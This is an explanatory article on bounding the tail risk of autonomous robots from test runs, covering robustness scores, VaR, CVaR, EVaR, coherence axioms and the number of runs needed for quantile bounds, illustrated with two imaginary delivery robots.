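# Bounding the tail risk of autonomous systems from test runs

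## What does it mean to verify risk from test runs?

Risk verification is a set of statistical methods for judging, from a limited number of test runs, how badly an autonomous system can behave. These systems include self-driving cars, underwater vehicles, and delivery, rescue and walking robots. Their behavior varies from run to run because the ground may be slippery, sensor readings are noisy and pedestrians change direction. Most runs go well, and safety depends mainly on the few that go badly. The methods summarize those few in one number and compute an upper limit for it. The tester chooses the small probability that the number's true value exceeds this limit.

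*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) points out that engineers commonly have a simulator that reproduces the uncertainties around a robot, but rarely have a closed-form mathematical model from which to calculate its risk. They therefore need to run the simulator many times and reason about the risk from the results.

### The procedure

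A *run* is one complete trial of the system, simulated or real. Many papers call it a rollout or a trajectory.

1. Draw a start state and a set of conditions at random from the *operating distribution*, the probability distribution of situations to which the guarantee will refer.
2. Run the system to the end.
3. Turn the whole run into a single number, the *cost* X, where higher is worse.
4. Repeat until there are n costs.
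5. Compute from these n costs an upper bound on some summary of the cost distribution, such as its average or the average of its worst part.
6. Compare the bound with a pass mark, and accept the system if the bound does not exceed it.

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a test of a four-legged robot that illustrates the first step. For each run, the testers randomly drew the robot's starting position and heading, the positions of four obstacles and the position of the goal, with every placement equally likely. They then let the robot walk for 150 time steps. The result would not carry over without further argument to a warehouse where boxes pile up near the doors, because the warehouse has a different operating distribution.

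The last two steps together limit the chance that an unsafe system passes. If the true value lies above the pass mark, the system should fail, and it can pass only if the computed bound falls below the true value. If the bound does so with probability at most δ, an unsafe system passes with probability at most δ. Vincent and colleagues prove this for each of the summaries they treat, and note that a plain estimate from the same runs offers no comparable guarantee. When the true average is just above the pass mark, the observed average falls below the mark about half the time.

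The test only protects against passing an unsafe system. A safe system can still fail, and with few runs it often will, because a bound computed from little data has to be well above the true risk.

### From a run to a cost

The tester chooses how to score a run. Vincent and colleagues allow a cost that adds up over time, such as the energy a robot uses, or simply 1 for failure and 0 for success. For safety constraints, it is more informative to measure the margin by which the system met or broke them. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, test a small autonomous racing car in a hallway. At every moment, they take the car's distance to the nearest wall and subtract the distance it must keep. The smallest margin over the run is the run's *robustness score*, which is positive if the car kept its distance throughout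 and negative if it ever came too close. The cost is the negative of this score.

Say the car must stay half a metre from the walls, and its closest approach in one run is 0.7 metres. The score is 0.2 and the cost is −0.2. In another run it comes within 0.3 metres, so the score is −0.2 and the cost is 0.2. Taking the smallest margin matters because an average over time could hide one near miss in a long stretch of good driving. The first run's score of 0.2 also means that any other path that stays less than 0.2 metres from that run's path at every moment keeps the required distance.

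Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements with deadlines, extends this scoring to tasks such as "reach the goal within a minute and always stay clear of people". The score of an "always" requirement is the smallest margin in the time window, and the score of an "eventually" requirement is the largest. Two requirements joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores, so even a nested requirement has a single score. Linear temporal logic, an older related language, only determines whether each run meets the requirement.

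*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) connected STL to the study of risk by treating the score as a random quantity and measuring how bad its unfavourable tail is. In *RTAMT*, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) present a software library that computes the score automatically for robots and other computer-controlled machines. Writing the requirement still takes judgement. Because "and" takes the lower number, a designer who combines a margin in metres with a margin in degrees has decided, perhaps without noticing, which of the two will usually set the score.

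### Two delivery robots

The running example is two imaginary robots that deliver parcels on a pavement and should stay at least one metre away from people. The cost of a run is the fraction of that metre the robot intrudes on at its closest approach: 0 if it never comes closer than a metre, 0.2 if it passes at 80 centimetres, and 1 if it touches someone. No cost can exceed 1, and the tester knows this *cost limit*, M = 1, before the first run but does not know the percentages.

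| Cost of the run | Closest approach | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m or more | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 80 cm | 7% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 70 cm | none | 3% |
| 0.5 | 50 cm | 2% | none |
| 1.0 | contact | 1% | none |

Most people would rather meet robot B. Whether a test prefers it as clearly depends on what the test looks at.

### Average, worst case and tail

Akella and colleagues divide the ways of judging an uncertain system into three kinds, following Wang and Chapman's *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021). The risk-neutral way takes the average. Robot A has an average cost of 0.034 and robot B has 0.023, so B ranks higher, but only by about a hundredth of the scale. A third robot that always passed people at 96.6 centimetres would never touch anybody but would have exactly the same average as A, because averaging hides harm that is rare and severe.

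Counting failures has the same problem as averaging costs, because the probability of failure is itself the average of a cost that is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it does not. Robots A and B both break the one-metre rule in 10% of runs, so their failure rates on that rule don't distinguish them. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) makes this objection to judging a system by its probability of meeting an STL requirement, because that probability doesn't measure how narrowly or comfortably the system meets it.

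Worst-case analysis, the basis of robust control, considers only the most severe outcome. Robot A scores 1.0 and robot B 0.3, which separates them sharply, but a robot that touched someone once in ten million runs would also score 1.0. Ignoring how rare an outcome is can leave a robot unable to act. Akella and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot in a collapsed building. If it plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable path through the rubble, but if it plans for the average, it may enter places that end the mission.

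The risk-aware approach lies in between and looks at the *tail*, the worst few per cent of outcomes. The tester picks a *tail fraction* α, such as 0.05 for the worst 5% of runs. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost at which the tail begins, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost within it. Both measures come from finance, where they describe portfolio losses. Cleaveland and colleagues describe such measures as a tuning knob between the average and the worst case. The description fits CVaR, which equals the plain average when α = 1 and climbs towards the worst case as α shrinks.

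Measuring tail risk has its own drawbacks. Somebody must choose α, and the mathematics doesn't determine the right value. The approach also needs probabilities, which a worst-case analysis does not. The two approaches can also favour different systems. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trained navigation controllers under a limit on CVaR, then checked them with reachability analysis, which encloses everything the robot could do under sensor errors of bounded size. The controllers' ranking by cost could differ from their ranking by this check.

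### Two probabilities: α and δ

A risk verification result contains two small probabilities that newcomers often confuse. In the statement "with 95% confidence, the average cost of the worst 5% of runs is at most 0.6", the 5% is α, the fraction of the robot's runs included in the average. It would still be part of the statement if the tester knew the robot's cost distribution exactly. The 95% is 1 − δ, where the *error rate* δ is the permitted probability that the test runs, by chance, produce a wrong bound.

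Luck can make robot A look safer than it is. In 100 independent runs, the probability of seeing no collision is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The probability of seeing no cost above 0.2 is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. So about one tester in twenty will get results that look better than robot B's typical results, despite having done everything correctly. No calculation can rule out such a batch of runs. As Vincent and colleagues note, without assumptions about the shape of the cost distribution, only bounds that hold with some probability are possible.

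They also showed the effect of δ in simulations of simple walking and swimming robots. They set δ to 0.2, computed a bound from 100 runs, and repeated this 1,000 times with fresh runs. They compared the bounds with a reference value from 10,000 runs. At least 80% of the bounds lay above the reference, as the theory requires, but for two of the four summaries some lay below it. In practice, a tester gets only one such bound and cannot tell from the data whether it lies above or below the reference.

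More runs help with δ, allowing either a tighter bound at the same confidence or higher confidence in the same bound, but they do not change α. Some industries specify both α and δ in their rules. Morreale and Novog (2010) describe the "95/95" criterion in nuclear safety analysis, which requires a plant model to meet its acceptance limits with 95% probability at 95% confidence.

δ limits how often an unsafe system passes, but it is easily misread as the share of passing systems that are unsafe. If a company tests twenty designs, all unsafe, at δ = 0.05, one may be accepted, and every design the company has accepted would then be unsafe.

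The papers also use β for different quantities. Akella and colleagues write β for the tail fraction α. Cleaveland and colleagues write β for 1 − α, so their β = 0.95 corresponds to the survey's α = 0.05. Vincent and colleagues write τ for 1 − α. *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026) uses β for the error rate.

### What the runs have to be like

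Every basic bound makes two assumptions. The first is that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one does not influence the next. The second is that the runs come from the distribution of interest, which means that the simulator or test track produces each situation and each response as often as real use will. Vincent and colleagues concede that neither assumption holds exactly in practice, since every simulator differs somewhat from the real world.

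Independence is easy to arrange in a simulator that resets itself and draws fresh random numbers. It takes more care on a physical robot, because batteries drain, joints wear, and a controller that learns between runs changes. Successive moments within a run depend heavily on each other, so a hundred runs of 150 steps count as a hundred independent observations, not 15,000. The number of runs is also the limit for methods that look at single time steps. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), on planning with noisy observations, estimates the distribution of the cost at a given step by collecting that step's cost from each of many independent runs, which gives one usable observation per run.

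Given the assumptions, the calculation does not depend on how the system works internally. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews a field of testing that treats the system as a black box. For the purpose of a statistical bound, Vincent and colleagues regard even the simulator as "an elaborate random number generator" that produces one cost value per run. The number of runs that a given α and δ require is therefore the same for a robot hand with twenty joints as for a cart on a rail, and the same whether a hand-written rule or a neural network is in control.

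Methods that reason about the system's equations do not have this advantage. Cleaveland and colleagues observe that formal analysis of neural-network controllers often requires full knowledge of the system, does not allow for randomness and takes a lot of computation. They describe their own approach as using data in place of that computation. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both sampling and formal methods.

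Complexity still matters in two ways. The same number of runs can take far longer on a complicated simulator. A complicated system may also have more kinds of failure that occur once in 10,000 runs, which a tester who looks at the worst 5% will hardly notice. Looking further into the tail means using a smaller α, which requires more runs.

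## Which numbers describe the tail, and what does each leave out?

Robots A and B each break the one-metre rule in 10% of runs, but A sometimes touches people and B never does. Three common measures of the tail are value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and entropic value-at-risk. Each turns a cost distribution and a tail fraction α into a single number, but they differ in how clearly they distinguish A from B. The robots' percentages are known, so every value here can be calculated directly; bounding the same values from a finite number of runs is a separate problem. The tail fraction is 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

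### Value-at-risk

VaR is the smallest cost that the system exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR(X) = min { z : P(X > z) ≤ α }

Robot A's cost exceeds 0 with probability 0.10, which is above the limit, and exceeds 0.2 with probability 0.03, which is within it. Its VaR is therefore 0.2. Robot B's cost also exceeds 0.2 with probability 0.03, so its VaR is 0.2 as well, and a tester who looks only at VaR cannot tell the two robots apart.

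VaR marks where the tail begins and does not depend on how large the costs are beyond that point. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an extreme example with α = 0.3. One controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. The VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second controller.

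A smaller α only partly helps. At α = 0.02, robot A's VaR is 0.5 and robot B's is 0.3, which puts them in the right order. At α = 0.01, robot A's VaR is still 0.5, because contact happens in exactly 1% of runs and the definition allows up to 1% of runs to exceed the VaR.

### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For robot A, the worst 5% of runs are the 1% with contact, which cost 1, the 2% that cost 0.5, and 2% out of the 7% that cost 0.2. Its CVaR is therefore (0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.2) / 0.05 = 0.48. For robot B it is (0.03 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.2) / 0.05 = 0.26.

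CVaR must include only part of the 0.2 group, but a common description of it, "the mean of the costs at or above VaR", includes the whole group. Akella and colleagues offer this description in a footnote to their survey as the more intuitive way to think about CVaR, and *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) uses it in a formal definition. It is correct when the cost distribution is continuous, a condition that Wang attaches to a similar formula in *Robustness issues on risk measures*. Robot A's distribution is not continuous. Its costs at or above 0.2 make up 10% of runs and average 0.34, well below the correct 0.48. Averaging only the costs strictly above 0.2 gives 0.67, which is too high. In general, CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002, *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk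 objective and constraints*). Here the weights are 2/5 and 3/5, so CVaR is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.48.

The difference between CVaR and the average of all costs at or above VaR matters a good deal in robot testing, where costs tend to cluster at a few values. If a robot collides in 4% of runs, with a cost of 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, its VaR at the 95% level is 0. Every run is then at or above VaR, so averaging those runs gives the plain mean of 0.04. The CVaR, which averages over only the worst 5% of outcomes, is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, twenty times as high.

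A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, avoids the problem:

CVaR(X) = min over z of { z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / α }

Here z is a trial value for the start of the tail, and max(X − z, 0) is the amount by which a run's cost goes beyond it. For robot A the expression in braces takes these values:

| z | Average excess over z | Excess divided by 0.05 | Total |
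|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.034 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest when z is the VaR, and there it equals the CVaR. Raising z by a small step increases the first term by that step and reduces the second by the step times P(X > z)/α, because only runs above z have an excess to lose. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction α of runs lie above z, and stops falling at the VaR, where no more than α do. With z at the VaR, every outcome in the worst fraction α is at least z, so their average is z plus their average excess, which is the second term. Runs exactly at z have no excess, so it makes no difference how many of them belong to the tail, and nobody has to split the 0.2 group by hand.

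A wrong guess for z in the formula can only overstate the risk. An optimiser can also adjust z and the system's design together, which is how Rockafellar and Uryasev compute VaR and minimise CVaR at the same time. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to distributions in which individual values have nonzero probability, as they do for both robots.

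CVaR is a single average over the tail, so a tail of only moderate intrusions can have the same CVaR as one with a few collisions and many near-harmless runs.

### Entropic value-at-risk

EVaR comes from the Chernoff inequality, which limits the probability of a high cost by means of an exponential average. For any t > 0 and any cost level c,

P(X ≥ c) ≤ E[e^(tX)] / e^(tc)

Set the right-hand side equal to α and solve for c. The result, ln(E[e^(tX)]/α)/t, is a level that the cost reaches with probability at most α. Each t gives a different level, and EVaR is the lowest of them (strictly, the infimum):

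EVaR(X) = inf over t > 0 of { ln(E[e^(tX)] / α) / t }

For robot A, the lowest value is about 0.785, at t ≈ 6.1. At that t, a run with contact has about 446 times the weight of a clean run in the exponential average, so the figure is close to the worst case even though contact is rare.

EVaR is never below CVaR. Because the exponential function curves upwards, e^(t·CVaR) is at most the average of e^(tX) over the worst fraction α of outcomes. That average is at most E[e^(tX)]/α, since the remaining outcomes can only add to the total. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that CVaR is at most ln(E[e^(tX)]/α)/t for every t > 0, and EVaR is the infimum of these bounds.

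| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| VaR | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CVaR | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| EVaR | 0.785 | 0.287 |
| Worst case | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Like CVaR, EVaR equals the average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero. It is harder than CVaR to explain to a regulator, because it is not the average cost of any identifiable group of runs. It also requires E[e^(tX)] to be finite for some t > 0, which is always true if the cost has an upper limit but is false for some heavy-tailed costs.

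There is also some doubt about whether EVaR is a tail measure, because its exponential average includes every run, even the good ones. Akella and colleagues list it as a tail measure, which they define as one that depends only on the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose robot A passed people at 80 centimetres in all the runs where it now keeps a full metre. The worst 5% would be the same, so CVaR would stay at 0.48, but EVaR would rise from 0.785 to about 0.819.

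### The coherence axioms

In 1999 Artzner and others proposed four properties that any sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. Here ρ is a risk measure, and X and Y are two costs that depend on the same random conditions.

- **Monotonicity:** if X is at most Y under all conditions, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- **Translation invariance:** adding a fixed cost c to every outcome adds c to the risk, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
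- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every cost by λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ, so ρ(λX) = λρ(X).
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

CVaR and EVaR satisfy all four. VaR satisfies the first three but fails subadditivity. For example, two of the robots that collide in 4% of runs each have a VaR of 0, because 4% is within the permitted 5%. If they work independently, the chance that at least one collides is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. This is over the limit, so the VaR of their combined cost is 1, which is more than the sum of their separate VaRs. With twenty such robots, each robot's VaR is still 0, but the chance of at least one collision is about 56%.

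Each robot has a CVaR of 0.8, so the two sum to 1.6. For the pair, both robots collide with probability 0.0016, and the rest of the worst 5% consists of runs with one collision. The pair's CVaR is therefore (0.0016 × 2 + 0.0484 × 1) / 0.05 = 1.032, which is below the sum, as it should be.

CVaR always passes this test, which follows from the minimisation formula. Let z₁ and z₂ be the best trial values for X and Y, and use z₁ + z₂ as the trial value for X + Y. The excess of the sum is at most the sum of the two excesses, so the total for X + Y is at most CVaR(X) + CVaR(Y). The CVaR of X + Y is the minimum over all trial values, so it cannot exceed this total.

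CVaR, like every coherent risk measure, can be written as the highest average loss over a set of altered probabilities, which links it to worst-case analysis.

### Why robots should use coherent measures

Majumdar and Pavone apply the banking argument to robots. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money before deployment to satisfy the agency that the owner can pay for repairs, crashes and delays. The risk of operating the robot is the size of the deposit. The axioms are then requirements that a sensible regulator would follow when setting deposits. A robot that costs more than another in every outcome needs at least as large a deposit (monotonicity), and an owner who deploys two robots together should not have to deposit more than two owners with one robot each would deposit in total (subadditivity).

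Majumdar and Pavone add two conditions to the original four. *Law invariance* requires costs with the same distribution to have the same risk. *Comonotone additivity* requires that if two costs always rise and fall together, their risks add, because neither cost offsets the other. CVaR, the average and the worst case satisfy all six conditions. Majumdar and Pavone also cite a theorem that any measure satisfying all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions. EVaR is coherent but fails comonotone additivity.

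Majumdar and Pavone's best evidence for their axioms is an example of what goes wrong without them. Many roboticists penalise variability by adding the variance to the average cost. The example compares two controllers under the same four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and is better under one disturbance. Yet average plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, so the robot would pick the second. The first controller's lower cost under the first disturbance increases its variance by more than it reduces its average.

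In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. This shows that regulators can adopt such a measure, though a bank's reasons for using it may not apply to a robot.

Coherence does not guarantee consistent judgements over time. Majumdar and Pavone show that a plan can have an acceptable CVaR from every situation the robot might reach after one step and an unacceptable one at the start. For example, a robot might be equally likely to end up on either of two streets, each with three equally likely outcomes. On one street it arrives 2 minutes late in one case and 2 minutes early in the other two. On the other street it arrives 1 minute late in one case and 1 minute early in the other two. With α = 2/3, CVaR averages the worst two of the three outcomes and is 0 on either street. At the start, all six outcomes are possible. The worst four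 are 2, 1, −1 and −1 minutes late, so the CVaR is 0.25 minutes. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure step by step along the run, but concede that the result is harder to interpret. A test of complete runs measures risk only from the start, so the problem mainly concerns robots that reassess their plans on the way.

### Objections to CVaR

Subadditivity is about sums, and many tests don't involve adding costs. Passing two people at 80 centimetres is not obviously as bad as passing one at 60. Majumdar and Pavone raise this difficulty themselves, with a humanoid robot whose cost combines the tilt of its torso and the drift of its gaze from a target. Nobody can run the torso without the gaze, so it's unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean, and they leave open whether such tasks should drop subadditivity and comonotone additivity. This seems right, but it removes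 only one of the two arguments against VaR. The other still applies, because the controller with the ten-billion cost is a single system and the example involves no addition. Subadditivity also remains relevant where harms do add up, as injuries and repair bills do across a fleet.

CVaR also depends on the numbers assigned to harms. Compare robot A with a robot C that passes people at 50 centimetres in 6% of runs and otherwise keeps its distance. A's CVaR is 0.48 and C's is 0.5, so A looks slightly safer. If the tester squares the intrusion, on the view that harm grows faster than distance shrinks, A's CVaR becomes 0.316 and C's becomes 0.25. C now looks safer, even though the robots behave as before and both scales put the outcomes in the same order. A ranking by VaR would stay the same because, as Gneiting (2009) notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quantiles follow any increasing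 change of scale.

The drawback of VaR's stability is that it ranks A above C on either scale, because A's collisions are too rare to affect it. Any measure that accounts for how much worse a collision is than a near miss needs a number for how much worse. Converting metres to centimetres is harmless, by positive homogeneity, but a nonlinear rescaling is a judgement about severity. Majumdar and Pavone address this with the axiom that costs are in money, which fixes the scale for repairs and delays but requires a price for injuries. A tester without such a price can at least choose the scale before the runs and check whether another reasonable scale would change the verdict.

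A more technical complaint about CVaR is that it is not *elicitable*, as Gneiting proves. He calls a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule gives its true value the best expected score. A regulator could use such a rule to judge, from a robot's later record, which of two companies better predicted its tail risk. VaR has a simple one. At α = 0.05, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which the actual loss exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short, and the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the VaR.

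Two more robots show why. One always passes people at 50 centimetres, for a cost of 0.5 in every run. The other touches someone in 2.5% of runs, for a cost of 1, and has a cost of 0 in the rest. Both have a CVaR of 0.5. If a fair coin decides before each run which robot is used, the cost is 1 in 1.25% of runs and 0.5 in half of them, and the CVaR is 0.625. Suppose a scoring rule did reward the true CVaR. For each robot alone, a forecast of 0.5 would have a better expected score than 0.625. The expected score under the coin toss is the average of the two, so 0.5 would also beat 0.625 there, even though 0.625 is the true CVaR.

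CVaR forecasts can be scored if forecasters also report VaR. When z is the correct VaR, CVaR is the average of z + max(X − z, 0)/α, and averages are elicitable. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) develops a way to compare forecasts of VaR and expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, across a class of scoring rules, so that the ranking doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of rule. The difficulty of scoring CVaR forecasts hardly matters for risk verification, because the tester computes a bound from the runs and has no rival forecasts to rank.

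The most important practical objection to CVaR is that its estimates react strongly to single observations. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, took 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's portfolio. At a tail fraction of 1%, the estimated VaR was 8.887 million dollars and the estimated CVaR 9.291 million. When they added one more scenario and increased its loss, the effect on VaR levelled off, but the effect on CVaR kept growing. An added loss of 20 million would raise the CVaR by about 12%, because it would be one of only roughly ten losses in the average. They find a general conflict between subadditivity and this kind of robustness, so the sensitivity is not specific to one estimator. Bartl and Eckstein (2024), in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, agree that changing a single data point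 can badly distort the usual estimate, and propose another estimator.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the outlier is. It may be a typing error in a bank's records, but in a robot test it may be the one collision in 100 runs, and a summary that hardly changed in response would be useless. In *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) argue that the classical notion of robustness does not suit risk measurement, and replace it with a graded one that trades robustness against sensitivity to the tail. A cost limit also reduces the effect of an outlier. With M = 1 and 100 runs, the estimate averages the worst five, so changing one run can move it by at most 0.2, and with 1,000 runs by at most 0.02. VaR can be unstable too. If robot A's share of runs with a cost above 0.2 rose from 5% to 5.1%, its VaR would jump from 0.2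 to 0.5, while its CVaR would hardly move.

### Different measures for different rules

A designer can use different measures for different risks. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule its own cost, risk measure and threshold, and ranks the rules by priority. Only risk above the threshold counts against a plan, so once the collision risk is low enough, less important rules can determine the choice. For example, a car might have to keep the CVaR of its collision cost under a strict limit and its average discomfort under a loose one. The method requires only one of the coherence axioms, monotonicity, so it also allows VaR.

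The paper's example is a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. The collision cost is the square of the impact speed. If the car slows down, some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross, so gentle braking makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely. At α = 0.001 the collision rule gives:

| Manoeuvre | Chance of collision | Average | VaR | CVaR | Worst case |
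|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 0 | 225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve by 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the same tail fraction, VaR and CVaR rank the first two manoeuvres in opposite orders. With VaR and a threshold of 0, keeping speed is the best plan because it breaks none of the lower-priority rules on lane-keeping, traffic flow and comfort. With a smaller α, keeping speed becomes unacceptable, and the best plan is either hard braking or swerving, depending on whether the lane-keeping rule allows a deviation of one metre. CVaR's ranking also depends on the cost scale. At α = 0.0012, it favours gentle slowing if the cost is squared speed (175 against 187.5) and keeping speed if the cost is speed itself (12.5 against 13.2).

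Only the collision cost is uncertain in this example. The other three costs are the same whatever the pedestrians do, so all the measures in the table give the same values for them, and the example does not test a mixture of measures. The follow-up, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), searches for the best controller in a simulated highway merge and uses CVaR for all of its rules, which cover collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort. Its guarantees assume a known limit on how fast each rule's risk changes as the controller's settings change. VaR can break that assumption because it jumps whenever a cluster of equal costs crosses the edge of the tail.

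## How many runs does it take to bound a failure rate or a quantile?

Robot A's VaR of 0.2 was calculated from its table of percentages. A tester without such a table must use test runs, and the simplest approach is to take the largest cost observed in n runs as an upper bound on VaR. The confidence in this bound depends only on n and α. The bound requires no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution and no cost limit M, because VaR does not depend on how large the costs beyond it are.

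### The largest observed cost

Let v be the true VaR.

1. A single run costs less than v with probability at most 1 − α.
2. Since the runs are independent, all n of them cost less than v with probability at most (1 − α)^n.
3. So the largest cost is at least v with probability at least 1 − (1 − α)^n.

Line 1 follows from the definition of VaR. For any cost below v, the system exceeds it with probability greater than α, so the system's cost is v or more with probability at least α.

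The bound is wrong with probability at most δ if (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which means

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| Tail fraction α | Runs for δ = 0.05 | Runs for δ = 0.01 | Runs for δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | about 13.8 million |

The number of runs needed rises slowly with the required confidence but quickly as the tail probability α shrinks. Cutting the chance of a wrong bound, δ, from one in twenty to one in a million takes less than five times as many runs. For small α, the number of runs is close to ln(1/δ)/α, or about 3/α at 95% confidence. If a run lasts 30 seconds, the 59 runs needed for α = 0.05 take half an hour, and the three million needed for α = 0.000001 take almost three years. Testers of very rare failures therefore turn to sampling methods that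 target failures.

Nuclear engineers call the rule Wilks' formula, and they commonly meet the 95/95 criterion with 59 runs of a plant model. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, the method is popular because it is simple and fits existing regulation.

This bound is simple, but it can lie far above the VaR. Robot A's true VaR is 0.2. After 59 runs, its largest cost is 1.0 with probability 45%, 0.5 with probability 39% and 0.2 with probability 16%. The largest cost is 0, and the bound therefore wrong, in only 0.2% of tests. This error rate is far below the permitted 5% because 10% of robot A's runs cost 0.2 or more, twice the share that the derivation assumes. Distribution-free bounds are often cautious in this way when costs cluster at a few values.

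### The same bound from scenario optimisation

*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) derives the formula differently. It looks for the smallest number ζ that is at least as large as every cost the system can produce. This optimisation problem has one constraint for each possible run, and nobody can list them all. Scenario optimisation replaces them with the n constraints from observed runs, so the solution is the largest observed cost.

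A general theorem by Campi and Garatti limits how badly such a solution can do on constraints that were not in the sample. For a convex problem with d unknowns, the probability that a new constraint is violated exceeds α with probability at most

Σ C(n, i) α^i (1 − α)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With the single unknown ζ, only the i = 0 term remains, which is (1 − α)^n, so the theorem gives the same result as the three-line derivation. It is more useful for fitting something with more unknowns, such as the smallest circle that contains the robot's stopping points. A circle has three unknowns, two for its centre and one for its radius, so at α = δ = 0.05 the tester needs 124 runs instead of 59.

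Akella and colleagues tried the method on simulations of the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that researchers can operate remotely. In each run, three robots started from random positions and drove to random goals within 30 seconds, while a filter on their controls was meant to prevent collisions. The robustness score combined two margins: the robots had to stay at least 0.15 metres apart throughout and had to come within 0.1 metres of their goals at some point. (The formula printed in the paper takes the smallest goal margin over time and the largest separation margin, the reverse of its own explanation. Anyone repeating the test should follow the explanation.)

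They chose α = 0.0275 and δ = 0.000001, which require 496 runs, and used 500. The lowest score was 0.0103, just on the safe side of zero. This gives 99.9999% confidence that at least 97.25% of runs would score 0.0103 or more. In 20,000 further runs, only 0.13% scored lower. If only the start and goal positions were random, then with the same confidence, at most 2.75% of start-and-goal combinations would lead to failure.

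They then repeated the procedure 50 times. Every bound met its guarantee, and at most 1.14% of runs fell below any one bound. With six robots instead of three, and still 500 runs per batch, the largest share was 1.46%. As the formula predicts, the number of runs did not have to grow with the number of robots.

In the repeats, the lowest of the 50 bounds for three robots was −2.26, so a tester who drew that batch could not have certified the system that the original batch certified. If 0.13% of runs score below 0.0103, a new batch of 500 has a 48% chance of containing at least one of them. Both bounds are valid for the same robots, but each depends on a single run and so varies as much as that run does.

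### Setting the worst runs aside

A tester with more runs than the formula requires need not use the largest cost as the bound. In another example, Akella and colleagues drew 5,000 values from a standard normal distribution and used the largest as a bound on VaR at α = 0.01. They did this 30 times, and even the lowest of the 30 bounds was about 0.78 above the true value of 2.33, because extra draws can raise the maximum but never lower it.

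Suppose the tester decides beforehand to set aside the r highest costs and to use the next one, the (r + 1)-th largest, as the bound. It falls below the true VaR only if at most r runs cost as much as the VaR or more. Each run does so with probability at least α, so the bound is wrong with probability at most

Σ C(n, i) α^i (1 − α)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to r

The best r is the largest for which this sum does not exceed δ. Vincent and colleagues state the same rule by counting up from the smallest cost. They use the k-th smallest cost, where k is the smallest index for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at most k − 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. This gives k = n − r.

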